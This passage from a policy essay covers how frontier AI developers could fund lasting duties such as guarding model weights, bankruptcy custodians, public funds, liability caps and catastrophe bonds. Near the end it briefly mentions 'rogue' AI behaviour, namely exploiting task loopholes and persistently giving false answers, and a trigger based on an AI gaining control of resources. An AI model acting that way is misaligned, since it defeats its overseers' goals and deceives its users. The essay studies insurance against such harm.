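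Anthropic can't easily cancel most of these contracts. In September, Reuters saw a draft prospectus with a smaller total of at least $518 billion. CNA's republished Reuters story, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, says about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Of the later total, Infobae reports that $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. Anthropic is also growing quickly, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it plans around a low-growth scenario so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

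If a developer with contracts like these went bankrupt, it could reject the ones it no longer wanted. Rejection counts as a breach, so the supplier gets a claim for damages, normally as a general unsecured creditor. The claim should be smaller if the supplier resells the capacity. But if demand for AI had fallen everywhere, suppliers would have trouble finding new customers, and their claims would be largest when several developers might be failing.

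A guarantee from another company may not reduce the total a failed developer owes, because a guarantor that pays can normally claim the money back from the bankrupt company. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report, describes a $63 billion deal to finance chips that Anthropic will lease. If Anthropic defaults, the chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the gap between the debt and what the equipment sells for, up to about $43 billion. This protects the financiers, but Broadcom would then become one of Anthropic's creditors.

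Suppose the example developer also has $20 billion left to pay on compute contracts, and its suppliers can recover half by reselling the capacity. Their claims for the other half add $10 billion to its unsecured debts. The table shows how much of the $2.2 billion in assured obligations would be paid with and without these claims.

| Where the $1.8 billion went | Received with $6 billion of other unsecured debts | Received with $16 billion |
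|---|---|---|
| The company spent it | $54 million (2.4%) | $24 million (1.1%) |
| The company kept it in its own accounts | $537 million (24%) | $242 million (11%) |
| The company paid it into a trust | $1.81 billion (82%) | $1.80 billion (82%) |

Payments to compute suppliers can also use up the estate during the bankruptcy. If the company keeps its models running in the hope of a sale, it must pay for the computing it uses as a cost of the bankruptcy, ahead of all unsecured creditors. If running the models lost $100 million a month, the example developer would use up the $200 million left after its secured loans in two months.

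### Selling the weights

A developer that leases its chips may have little to sell except its models. If US law protects model weights at all, it usually protects them as trade secrets, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. The owner of a trade secret has to take reasonable steps to keep it confidential, so a failing developer that cuts its security team could lose both the weights and their legal protection. Creditors therefore have some reason to pay for security until the models are sold.

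Courts have provided little guidance so far. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found "virtually no" bankruptcy cases involving AI assets, and the Builder.ai case, an early failure, mostly concerned alleged fraud. Most legal analysis also covers companies that build on someone else's model. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, excludes companies that both develop and provide their own models, as frontier developers do.

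Rival developers and cloud companies are the most obvious buyers. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) also describes funds that look for training data in failed companies, and these funds might well bid for models too. A court can let the buyer take the assets free of most claims over the seller's past conduct. But if the developer trained the model on pirated books, the buyer may still be liable for its own use of the model. That risk could deter a reputable company with money to lose but do little to deter a buyer beyond the reach of US courts.

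Old weights may also be worth less than it costs to keep them. If the example developer's weights would sell for $10 million but its continuing duties cost $40 million a year, a bankruptcy trustee without a duties account would want to abandon the weights or sell them quickly to almost anyone.

A judge's main concern in a bankruptcy sale is getting a good price for creditors, so other laws have to prevent a dangerous sale. Privacy law can restrict the sale of users' personal data. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the court held that state privacy laws still applied to the sale, as Baker Donelson explains. A court can also appoint a privacy ombudsman, who reports on the sale but can't veto it. The federal government can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, and competition law may block a sale to a rival. None of these rules requires an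 American investment fund buying an AI developer's models to show that it can protect the model weights from theft.

A licence that required the regulator's consent to any transfer of weights would fill this gap. The 23andMe ruling suggests that such a condition would probably still apply in bankruptcy. The regulator should base its decision on the buyer's security, not on the bankrupt developer's debts, because the US Supreme Court ruled in FCC v. NextWave (2003) that the Federal Communications Commission could not cancel a bankrupt company's radio licences over missed payments for them.

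Even a carefully chosen buyer may not get the only copy of a model's weights. Baker Donelson notes that some licensees can keep their rights after a bankrupt owner rejects the licence, and that a sale generally doesn't remove those rights. A customer licensed to hold the weights could therefore still have them after the developer has failed, so the regulator needs a list of all copies before the auction.

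### Appointing a custodian

A bank acting as trustee can pay for security, but it can't revoke an engineer's password or find a forgotten copy of a model. An AI developer's security staff may leave as soon as they stop being paid, much as the guards protecting Quanta's oil did. The people who know the systems may leave even earlier, as most of Character.AI's staff did.

The developer should have to appoint a custodian before it releases a model. The custodian could be a security firm or a public agency, as long as it has trained staff, access to the buildings and accounts where the weights are stored, and a current list of every copy. Its contract should be with the trust, so that the developer's bankruptcy doesn't end it. The custodian also needs its own agreement with any cloud company that stores the weights, because an unpaid cloud company could otherwise lock it out.

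The trust's money is outside the bankruptcy estate, but the weights are inside it, so the custodian can't simply take them. An exception to the automatic stay may help. According to GAO, a government agency can continue to enforce its regulatory powers during a bankruptcy but can't use the exception to collect a money judgment. An order to let the custodian guard the weights has a good chance of qualifying, while an order to pay $40 million a year for guards would not. If the trust is already paying for guards, the regulator only needs the first order.

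The custodian should start work before the company files for bankruptcy. US courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that take away a company's rights for filing, and the security team may have left by then. Better triggers include a missed payroll, an unpaid storage bill, or a security team below an agreed size.

The main drawback is that the custodian could leak or steal the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting a backup copy and splitting the key between the custodian and another institution, which releases its half only when the regulator confirms that a trigger has occurred. The custodian should also practise the takeover every year, because a list of passwords goes out of date quickly.

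The duties account could pay some of the developer's staff to stay and help the custodian find and secure every copy, and destroy those that nobody needs. The custodian would then guard the rest until an approved buyer took them or a public body took over guarding them permanently. Paying 20 engineers $300,000 each to stay for six months would cost $6 million, or 15% of the example developer's yearly budget for continuing duties.

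## Handing long-lasting duties to a public or industry fund

The example developer's duties account can pay a custodian for 30 years. If the weights still need guarding after that, or the custodian goes out of business first, someone else has to take over. Governments have agreed to take on similar duties for waste sites and nuclear reactors, usually in return for a payment, which is hard to set when the work may continue for a century.

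### The US Post-closure Liability Trust Fund

The idea of a permanent fund for hazardous waste sites came from industry. In the late 1970s, GAO quoted an industry association that argued nobody could count on any company, surety or insurer to stay solvent forever. It also said companies couldn't build new sites if they had to carry unlimited liabilities for closed ones. The association proposed a federal fund, paid for by a surcharge on waste disposal.

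The US Congress created the Post-closure Liability Trust Fund in 1980. The fund would take over a site owner's entire liability, under any law, if the site had a federal permit, had followed the relevant rules and had closed properly. The owner first had to monitor the site for up to five years to show no substantial likelihood of a leak. The transfer would take effect 90 days after the owner notified the EPA, unless regulators found that the site had not met a condition or that they needed more information.

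From October 1983, disposal sites paid a tax into a federal fund of $2.13 for each dry ton of hazardous waste that would remain after closure. The Senate Finance Committee's *Superfund Revenue Act of 1985* (1985) reported that the tax raised less than $5.9 million in its first year. Congress had planned to suspend the tax whenever the fund held more than $200 million, but reaching that amount would have taken about 34 years at that rate. If claims exceeded the balance, the fund would pay them in the order they became final, so victims with the latest claims would have to wait.

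The committee recommended repealing the fund, mainly because the government's liability would have no limit. State laws partly determined what victims could claim, and those laws could change. A few leaks might empty the fund and force Congress to raise taxes. The committee also worried that owners would have less reason to build durable sites, and that the fund made burying waste cheaper relative to treating it.

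The sites that paid the tax also weren't always the ones that could benefit from the fund. A storage site paid nothing, but it could become a disposal site just before closing and hand its liability to the fund. A site with an interim permit paid the tax but could never use the fund if it failed to get a final permit.

The fund had taken over no liabilities by the time of the committee's report, and Congress repealed it in October 1986. Congress backdated the repeal to October 1983 and let companies claim refunds of the tax, according to a note in *42 U.S.C. § 9641* (2018).

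Owners remained liable, but it was still unclear who would pay for leaks decades later. In 1990, GAO found that the EPA required barriers against leaks and some financial assurance, but needed better data on how well its disposal rules worked before it could choose a long-term funding method. GAO recommended a detailed strategy for collecting the data and comparing the options. According to GAO's later record, the EPA did not plan to write one, but it did finish a rule on liners and leak detection, which dealt with shorter-term risks. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

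### Germany's single payment

In 2017, Germany's nuclear operators paid about €24.1 billion into a public fund, KENFO, and the federal government took over the cost of storing and disposing of their radioactive waste. Clean Energy Wire reported that the payment consisted of a basic amount of more than €17 billion and a 35.5% risk surcharge of more than €6 billion. The operators still have to dismantle their reactors and package the waste.

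KENFO has no plans to collect more money, so federal taxpayers will pay for any overrun. Because the deal could amount to a subsidy, the European Commission (2017) reviewed it under its state aid rules and concluded that the support was proportionate.

The fund has to last until the end of the century. Net Zero Investor reports that the fund aims for an average return of 3.7% after inflation and paid out €805 million in 2024. If its spending stayed constant in real terms from 2017 to 2100, a 3.7% return would let it spend about €940 million a year. At a 2% return, the same spending would require about €38 billion at the start, almost €14 billion more than at 3.7%. That difference is more than twice the risk surcharge. The calculation excludes any increase in the cost of the work, and Germany has not yet chosen a site for its final repository.

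Belgium later agreed to a similar deal. According to a decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the nuclear operator would pay €15 billion in return for a cap on its liability for nuclear waste. The Belgian public therefore carries the risk of costs above the cap.

### Britain's guarantee and public top-ups

Britain created its Nuclear Liabilities Fund in 1996 to pay for retiring eight nuclear power stations. The fund started with £223 million and later received regular contributions from the stations' owner. The government guarantees to cover any shortfall, so taxpayers bear the risk of a cost overrun.

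The government added £5.07 billion to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund in 2020 and £5.61 billion in 2022. Together, these top-ups equal about half of the £20.7 billion the fund held in March 2025, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025). The National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022) found that the estimated cost of decommissioning had almost doubled in real terms since 2004–05, to £23.5 billion.

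The 2022 payment overstates the cost to taxpayers, because the fund needed it mainly to cover a rise in corporation tax, so some of the money will return to the government. The fund will pay more than £100 billion in tax over its life, according to a forecast in evidence published by the UK Parliament.

The guarantee also gave the stations' owner, EDF Energy, less reason to control costs. Under the original agreement, the fund reimbursed EDF for all qualifying work, however inefficient. A new agreement in 2021 lets EDF gain or lose up to £100 million depending on how well it removes the fuel from seven of the stations and hands them over. But EDF's estimates for removing the fuel ranged from £3.1 billion to £8 billion, so the most it can gain or lose is only about 2% of the difference between the lowest and highest estimates. Hunterston B was the first station to finish removing its fuel,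 on time and on budget, in April 2025.

A public agency will take over the seven stations after their fuel has been removed. The National Audit Office noted that the government had irrevocably committed to this before the agency could know what condition the stations would be in.

### Taking over carbon storage sites

Companies that store carbon dioxide underground face a similar problem, because the gas has to stay there long after they stop injecting it. Under Alberta's Mines and Minerals Act, operators pay into the Post-closure Stewardship Fund for each tonne they inject. The province takes responsibility for the site when it issues a closure certificate.

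The EU's 2009 directive on carbon storage sets stricter conditions for transferring responsibility to the state. The operator must show that the gas is completely and permanently contained, and normally has to wait at least 20 years after closure. It must also pay at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring. The state can recover later costs if the operator was at fault, for instance by concealing information.

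| Scheme | What companies pay | What the public takes over | Who pays for an overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Post-closure Fund, repealed in 1986 | $2.13 per ton of waste | All of the owner's liability for a closed site | Late claimants, unless Congress adds money |
| Germany | €24.1 billion, once | Waste storage and disposal | Federal taxpayers |
| Britain | A starting sum and regular contributions | Any shortfall in the fund, and later seven of the stations | UK taxpayers |
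| Alberta | A charge per tonne of carbon dioxide | The closed storage site | The province |
| EU carbon storage directive | At least 30 years of expected monitoring costs | The closed storage site | The state, unless the operator was at fault |

### West Virginia's pool and the ERP mines

An industry pool is meant to keep these costs away from taxpayers by making companies cover one another's failures. US coal law normally requires a bond large enough to restore each mine. A state can instead accept smaller bonds and pay the rest from a shared fund, if the fund always has enough money to restore the mines in default.

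Since 2001, West Virginia has capped its bonds for restoring coal mines at $5,000 an acre. *A Cautionary Tale Out of West Virginia* reports that these bonds have historically covered about 10% of the actual cost. A tax of 27.9 cents on each ton of coal funds a pool that pays for the rest. When mining declines, the tax raises less money just as more mines need restoring. State auditors found that the pool's $190 million covered less than 40% of its projected liability over 20 years.

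The failure of one large company could also overwhelm the pool. ERP Environmental Fund, whose chief executive was new to coal mining, took over more than 100 mining permits after Patriot Coal went bankrupt in 2015. Patriot had sold its valuable West Virginia mines to another company. The state opposed the transfer at first, but it had few alternatives. It estimated that restoring the land would cost $230 million, but ERP had $115 million in surety bonds.

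The state sent ERP 160 violation notices and 118 orders to stop work, but the problems continued. In early 2020, ERP laid off all its employees. The state would usually have revoked the permits, collected the bonds and restored the mines with money from the pool. Instead, it asked a court to put ERP into receivership, so that a court-appointed manager could use ERP's remaining assets for the clean-up. Harold Ward, the head of the state's mining division, told the court that the surety might not be able to pay $115 million at once and that taking over the mines would overwhelm the pool.

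The pool held $174 million. If the surety, Indemnity National, had paid in full, restoring ERP's land would have left $59 million for ERP's polluted water and every other failed mine in the state. Without any payment from the surety, restoring the land alone would have cost $56 million more than the pool held. Indemnity National also provided about two-thirds of the state's coal bonds, so its failure would have left many working mines without bond coverage.

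Receivership gave the state a chance to recover something from ERP, but it postponed finding out whether the surety and the pool could meet their obligations. The state then let Indemnity write another $170 million in bonds. In 2021, a critical audit prompted legislators to lend $50 million of public money to a new mining insurer. The pool had made it dangerous for the regulator to enforce its own rules, and taxpayers took on some of the risk anyway.

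A pool of frontier AI developers would have even fewer members. Suppose five developers each have continuing duties that would cost $900 million, and each pays $180 million into a pool that can cover one failure. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing over the next decade, there is about an 8% chance that at least two will fail and the pool will fall short. But if there is instead a 10% chance that a slump in demand for AI will ruin all five, there is a 10% chance that the pool will cover only a fifth of the cost. A pool should therefore supplement each developer's own trust, not replace it.

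### Conditions for a sound transfer

Before a public body takes over a duty, it should know what it is accepting. A waste site's owner can show that nothing is leaking. An AI developer should have to hand over a list of the model's copies, proof that it has destroyed those nobody needs, and an independent security test of the rest. If a copy is missing, the public body can still guard the others, but it can't certify that the model is contained.

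The company should then remain responsible during a waiting period, so that hidden problems have time to appear. Five years of monitoring is weak evidence that a landfill liner will hold, because a liner may last for decades before it fails. A few years without signs of theft are also weak evidence that nobody has stolen a model, because a thief can use a copy in secret. A developer still in business can guard a retired model during the waiting period, but if the developer has failed, its trust has to pay a custodian to do so.

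The price should cover the expected cost plus a margin for risk, because the public body can't ask for more later. Suppose a public body takes over the example developer's weights ten years after closure, with 20 years of the original term left. At $40 million a year and a 2% real return, the remaining work would cost $654 million. A 35.5% surcharge, as in Germany, would raise the price to $886 million.

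If the trust had spent and earned as planned, it would hold only the $654 million. The developer would therefore need to add $190 million before closure, which would grow to cover the $232 million surcharge ten years later. This would raise the target for its duties account from $0.90 billion to about $1.09 billion.

The public body should also be able to recover its costs if the company hid a problem. It could recover little from a company that no longer exists, so the trust should hold back any surplus for several years after the transfer, and any parent company of the developer should remain liable for concealment. Every eligible developer should pay into the scheme from the day it releases a model. Otherwise, a company could join just before it closes, as storage sites could under the 1980 law.

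### Whether a transfer makes companies careless

A company that expects the government to take over its site has less reason to build it well. Suppose a better landfill liner costs $5 million and would prevent $20 million in leak damage, but $18 million of that damage would happen after the transfer. The owner would be spending $5 million to avoid only $2 million in damage, so it would choose the cheaper liner.

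Basing the transfer fee on the quality of the site can correct this. If the better liner also reduced the fee by $10 million, the owner would save $12 million in total, $7 million more than the liner costs. The American tax of $2.13 a ton included no such discount. An AI scheme could charge less for a model with few copies and strong security, although an inspector would have to be able to distinguish such models from others.

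A transfer also does little damage to incentives if the company would no longer have existed when payment was due. A company that expects to dissolve has little reason to worry about costs that arrive afterward, and once dissolved it can't look after its old site. Making it pay a fee while it still has money is better than leaving it with a liability it will never meet.

This reply is weaker for a large company that could keep paying for decades. Germany's nuclear operators included some of Europe's biggest utilities, and taxpayers took over a risk that those companies might have continued to bear. The government reasonably wanted to secure the money without bankrupting them, but the companies' payment then has to compensate the public for the risk. An AI developer with a healthy business should normally keep guarding its own weights.

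### AI superfunds and guarantee schemes

Proposals for public AI funds have mostly concerned harm to the public, and less often the duties a developer leaves behind when it closes. In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) suggests charging AI developers for public costs such as recovering from cyberattacks. Large companies that adopt AI could also pay to support workers who lose their jobs. His model is Vermont's Climate Superfund Act, which charges companies a share of the state's climate costs if they have emitted more than about a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases.

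Dividing the bill is harder for AI than for carbon emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but there is no similar unit for a model's contribution to cyberattacks. Frazier argues that companies' shares should be easier to work out because a handful of them dominate the market, but a model with few users could be responsible for most of the attacks if it had weak safeguards. He accepts that the scheme depends on calculating each company's share fairly, which he calls "a big if".

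A charge imposed after the harm also collects nothing from a developer that has already failed. The federal Superfund, which Congress created in 1980 to clean up abandoned waste sites, instead taxed crude oil and 42 chemicals in advance. Congress divided the tax according to the types of waste found at known sites, so petrochemicals bore 65%, inorganic chemicals 20% and petroleum 15%. An AI fund could similarly tax developers' revenue now and adjust the rates as evidence of harm accumulates.

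Taxing in advance does not guarantee that a fund will be large enough. In 1985, the EPA expected that by September it would have cleaned up only 15 of its 538 priority sites and the Superfund would have less than $10 million left to commit. A tax on revenue would also charge careful and careless developers the same rate.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a fund for people who would struggle to win a lawsuit. Courts often limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen, but some AI systems behave in ways nobody could have predicted. The proposed guarantee schemes are modelled partly on those that protect customers of financial firms. The AI industry would provide at least some of the money, and victims could get compensation without a long and expensive case.

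A fund that compensates people for unforeseeable harm could also pay valid claims against developers that have closed, because it could outlast any developer. The EU's product liability directive already lets member states arrange this. Valid claims would be easier to budget for than unforeseeable harm, because for the latter the fund would have no past cases to guide its estimates and no court finding of what a company owed. The fund would need fixed payment scales and an overall limit, and it should be able to recover money from a developer if documents later showed that the developer had foreseen the harm.

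### Which AI duties a public body could perform

Guarding the weights of retired models is probably the long-term AI duty best suited to a public body. Governments already protect nuclear material and classified records for decades, and one secure facility could hold models from several failed developers. The public body could also fulfil a developer's promise to preserve its models after the company no longer exists, if the developer pays for this in advance.

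One break-in at a public vault could expose many models, and a government might be tempted to use them for intelligence or military work. The law should limit the public body to storage and require a court order for any other use. Part of each encryption key should stay with an institution outside the government, so that officials can't open the vault alone.

The public body would also need staff before the first developer failed. The National Audit Office warned that the company taking over Britain's reactors would have to expand from 12 sites to 19, and that preparing to manage a station and getting the regulator's approval could take up to two years. The existing staff knew their stations well and were likely to have skills the new owner would need. Like the custodian, the public body should practise taking over a model while the developer is still healthy.

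Reducing the danger before a transfer can save a lot of money. EDF estimated that a closed nuclear station costs about £140 million a year to maintain while it still contains fuel, and £25 million to £35 million once the fuel is gone. Destroying a model's weights eliminates the cost of guarding them. The public body should therefore accept weights only if there is a good reason to keep them, such as a lawsuit that needs them as evidence or a funded promise to preserve them, and should review that reason every few years.

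A public body could also store a defunct developer's records and publish warnings about the developer's openly released models. It should be much more cautious about taking over claims for damages, since unlimited liability was the Senate committee's main worry about the 1980 fund. The example developer's claims account should therefore stay in its trust.

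## Covering losses larger than one company can pay

A developer can't reasonably save enough to cover a catastrophe. Suppose the example developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a loss as large as Hurricane Katrina's $125 billion. The expected loss is $125 million a year. The developer could afford to save that much, but after ten years it would have only $1.25 billion, or 1% of the loss. Holding the full $125 billion would cost about $10 billion a year in lost returns, eighty times the expected loss. Selling the whole business, even at its peak value, would raise only $32 billion.

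Insurance can't easily cover losses this large, because a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind over 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the total loss has no clear upper limit, and that customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. Money for a catastrophe therefore has to come partly from other companies, investors or taxpayers.

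### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the threat of enormous claims was keeping private companies out of nuclear power. The act makes a reactor's owner responsible for all the damages that courts award to the public after an accident, but caps the total. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of funding. The owner must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damages are higher, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, paying up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this adds about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the act doesn't specify a source for the money.

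The private insurance is cheap. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the cover. Companies owe the industry payments, known as retrospective premiums, only if an accident uses up that insurance.

The largest payout so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, roughly half of the $140 million of cover available at the time. No accident has needed money from the industry layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

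The industry layer would probably be slow to collect. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the full amount would take almost seven years. Until an accident happens, this layer is also only a promise to pay, much like coal companies' self-guarantees.

The cap could leave victims unpaid as well. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima, Japan, involved three reactors and has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, so Congress would have to consider whether to cover the remaining half or so of the damage. Congress made "full and prompt compensation" its goal in 1988, but a future Congress would still have to vote for the money.

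The government's role in covering nuclear liability has shrunk as the industry has grown. At first, reactor owners had $60 million of insurance and the government promised another $500 million. By November 1982, enough reactor owners were sharing the cost that the federal indemnity for large reactors ended, according to the NRC's 2021 report to Congress. An AI scheme could start the same way, but far fewer companies would share the cost. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion.

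Price-Anderson deals fairly well with sales and failures. The obligation to contribute belongs to whoever holds the reactor's licence, so it passes to a buyer. If the owner responsible for an accident fails, the insurers and the other owners still have to pay. The San Onofre 1 reactor in California no longer operates but remains in the scheme. An AI developer could remain in a scheme like this after withdrawing its models, for as long as copies of them exist.

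### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts the nuclear rules to frontier AI. The adapted rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A law might define these by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the use of certain weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would be liable even if it had been careful, and victims could not sue anyone else. The law would cap what the developer owed and require it to buy insurance.

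Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay. A liability cap well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore make it pay more. At its $32 billion peak, the example developer has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a $125 billion loss. Without insurance, its owners can lose only $32 billion, so the risk costs them an average of $32 million a year. If the law capped liability at $100 billion and required insurance for all of it, a fair premium would be $100 million a year. Victims would receive $100 billion instead of at most $32 billion, though $25 billion of their losses would remain unpaid.

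Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. He also argues that AI's benefits to the rest of society justify keeping premiums affordable. These are reasonable arguments for limiting what developers owe, but they don't explain why victims should bear the remaining losses. $200 billion would cover 1.25% of the pandemic's $16 trillion cost to the United States.

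It is also unclear who would sell the cover. Insurers have no record of past disasters, so they would have to set premiums by modelling how one could happen. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which is 0.3% of a $100 billion requirement. Trout and colleagues now say that traditional insurers can't provide most of the money for catastrophes. They propose a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that the developers would own together, like one that US nuclear operators use. Until the mutual had built up enough money, a law requiring $100 billion of cover would effectively ban frontier development.

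If the developer failed, the insurer would still owe victims, provided the policy covered harm that appeared after the premiums stopped. This condition matters more under Trout's rules because victims would have nobody else to sue. The families who sued Character.AI could also make claims against Google, but a law that made only the developer liable would remove that option.

### A government indemnity with a price

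Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government cover losses that no insurer would, and charge developers for the coverage. A developer would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in regular surveys how likely those disasters were. If the experts thought a run had a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million.

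Developers would have a reason to play down the danger, so Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the others will answer. The method pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so an expert can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. The agency could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee, and most of the experts would have no stake in the result.

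The method rewards experts for honest estimates, but those estimates could still be wrong. The experts would be estimating the chance of events that have never happened, and the method can't detect a mistake they all share. Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing. Even a rough estimate may be better than the old nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an owner could reduce them only by building a smaller plant.

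This scheme would suit long-term liabilities well because the developer pays before it trains the model, and the government's promise doesn't depend on who owns the company later or whether it still exists. But Trout would spend the fees on safety research instead of building up a reserve, so taxpayers would have to provide the money after a disaster.

### Making other developers pay

Under Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, the other frontier developers would pay once the responsible one ran out of money. A formula would divide the bill according to each company's riskiness, measured by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. If the example developer caused $50 billion of harm and could pay $10 billion, its four rivals would owe the remaining $40 billion. With 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the risk, they would owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4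 billion.

A developer might take more risks if its rivals had to pay for some of the damage, but Friedman replies that the developer would have to exhaust its own money first, so its owners would still lose everything. Rivals would also have a reason to watch the developer, share safety tools and agree on outside audits. At present, the public bears the losses from a developer's recklessness and has much less power to stop it than rivals do.

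He would allow exceptions if a bankruptcy could make the world less safe, for example because the company was close to a major safety discovery or a less careful rival might buy its assets. The other developers' payments could then be loans, which the responsible company would repay over time. That would let a useful company stay in business, but its shareholders might keep some of their money while its rivals paid for its accident.

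Like the industry pool in the previous section, this scheme works badly if developers fail together. By May 2012, a little over a year after the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down all its reactors, including the undamaged ones. A serious AI accident could similarly lead governments to suspend other developers' models and investors to sell shares across the industry. The rival that owed $16 billion might then go bankrupt too, leaving more for the others to pay. Large technology groups with other sources of income would be less likely to go bankrupt. A yearly limit on payments, like the nuclear one, would also help, although victims would wait longer for their money.

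In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman suggests that developers could insure one another through a mutual, as many of the largest US law firms do. The mutual would help most if developers paid into it before an accident, while they could still raise money.

The formula also measures a developer's size better than its safety. A developer that doubled its security budget would owe the same share as before, unless the formula counted security. Rivals would owe nothing until a court found the original developer liable, and liability could be difficult to prove if criminals had used a stolen model.

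The law would also have to stop developers from leaving the scheme before they have to pay. It could fix each developer's share when the harmful model is released, and require anyone who buys one of the companies to take over its share. Otherwise, a developer could avoid paying its share by selling its AI business to a new company with little money, much as Woodside sold the Northern Endeavour.

### Catastrophe bonds

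Insurers use catastrophe bonds to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money and receive high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds for AI. The developer would pay the interest, called a coupon. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the money would be released for payouts if a disaster happened.

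Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year and would demand four to six times that amount on top. The yearly coupon, as a share of the bond's value, is then

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

Five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds, at most 0.4% of the $125 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. But even at the lowest rate, 10%, the coupons on a $125 billion bond would cost $12.5 billion a year, more than three-quarters of the example developer's peak revenue.

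Bonds aren't a cheap substitute for cash, either. The example developer gives up about 8% a year on money in a trust. If it also expected to lose 2% a year to disasters, cash would cost it about 10% a year, the same as the cheapest bond. The bond's advantage is that it brings in money the developer doesn't have.

Part of the coupon would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety, so careful developers would pay less. Organisations that test AI systems could supply the measurements. The coupon would give developers a reason to improve their safety every year, whereas Friedman's formula affects what they pay only after a disaster.

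A bond also needs a clear rule for when it pays. Paying after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, is faster, but the payout may not match the actual harm. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry reach a set total. This avoids arguments over which developer was responsible, but gives each developer less reason to be careful.

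Reti and Weil suggest that a measurable event move the bond's money into escrow and that a court later release it. This would prevent some mistaken payouts, but the bond still wouldn't pay out for a disaster that the measurement failed to detect, such as an attack using secretly copied weights. Leung and colleagues think the lack of an accepted measure is the main reason AI catastrophe bonds don't exist yet. A model's outage or withdrawal may be a poor measure of its users' losses.

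Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market, whereas a major AI disaster probably would. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch. Reti and Weil reply that investors could also bet against technology shares, so that their winnings offset their losses on the bonds. This could work for a small market, but investors would want a higher coupon to cover the cost of those bets.

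The money in a bond remains available if the developer goes bankrupt, because the developer never owned it. But the bond covers only disasters during its term, often three to five years, and a failed developer can't pay the coupons. The developer could pay them in advance, which would cost $180 million for a three-year, $500 million bond with a 12% coupon. If someone bought the company, the bond would have to cover the same models under their new owner.

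### Bonds for rogue AI behaviour

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026, *Data & Policy*) applies the idea to harm from "rogue" behaviour by today's AI systems, such as exploiting a loophole in a task or persistently giving false answers. Each developer would choose the event that its bond covered. Independent auditors would rate how well the developer managed its risks, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return they wanted. The investors' money would be held in escrow, so victims could still collect if the developer failed during the bond's term.

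In their model, an investor can put one unit of money into a safe asset and get back *r*, or buy a bond and get back *R*. If the harmful event happens, the bond pays the investor nothing. If the event has probability *p* and the investor's aversion to risk is *a*, the two choices are equally attractive when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*^(−*aR*)) = 1 − *e*^(−*ar*).

A riskier bond must offer a higher return. For example, if *a* is 1 and the safe asset earns 2%, the bond must earn about 5.7% when the event has a 2% chance of happening, and about 24% when it has a 10% chance. If the chance is above about 36%, no return is high enough to attract the investor.

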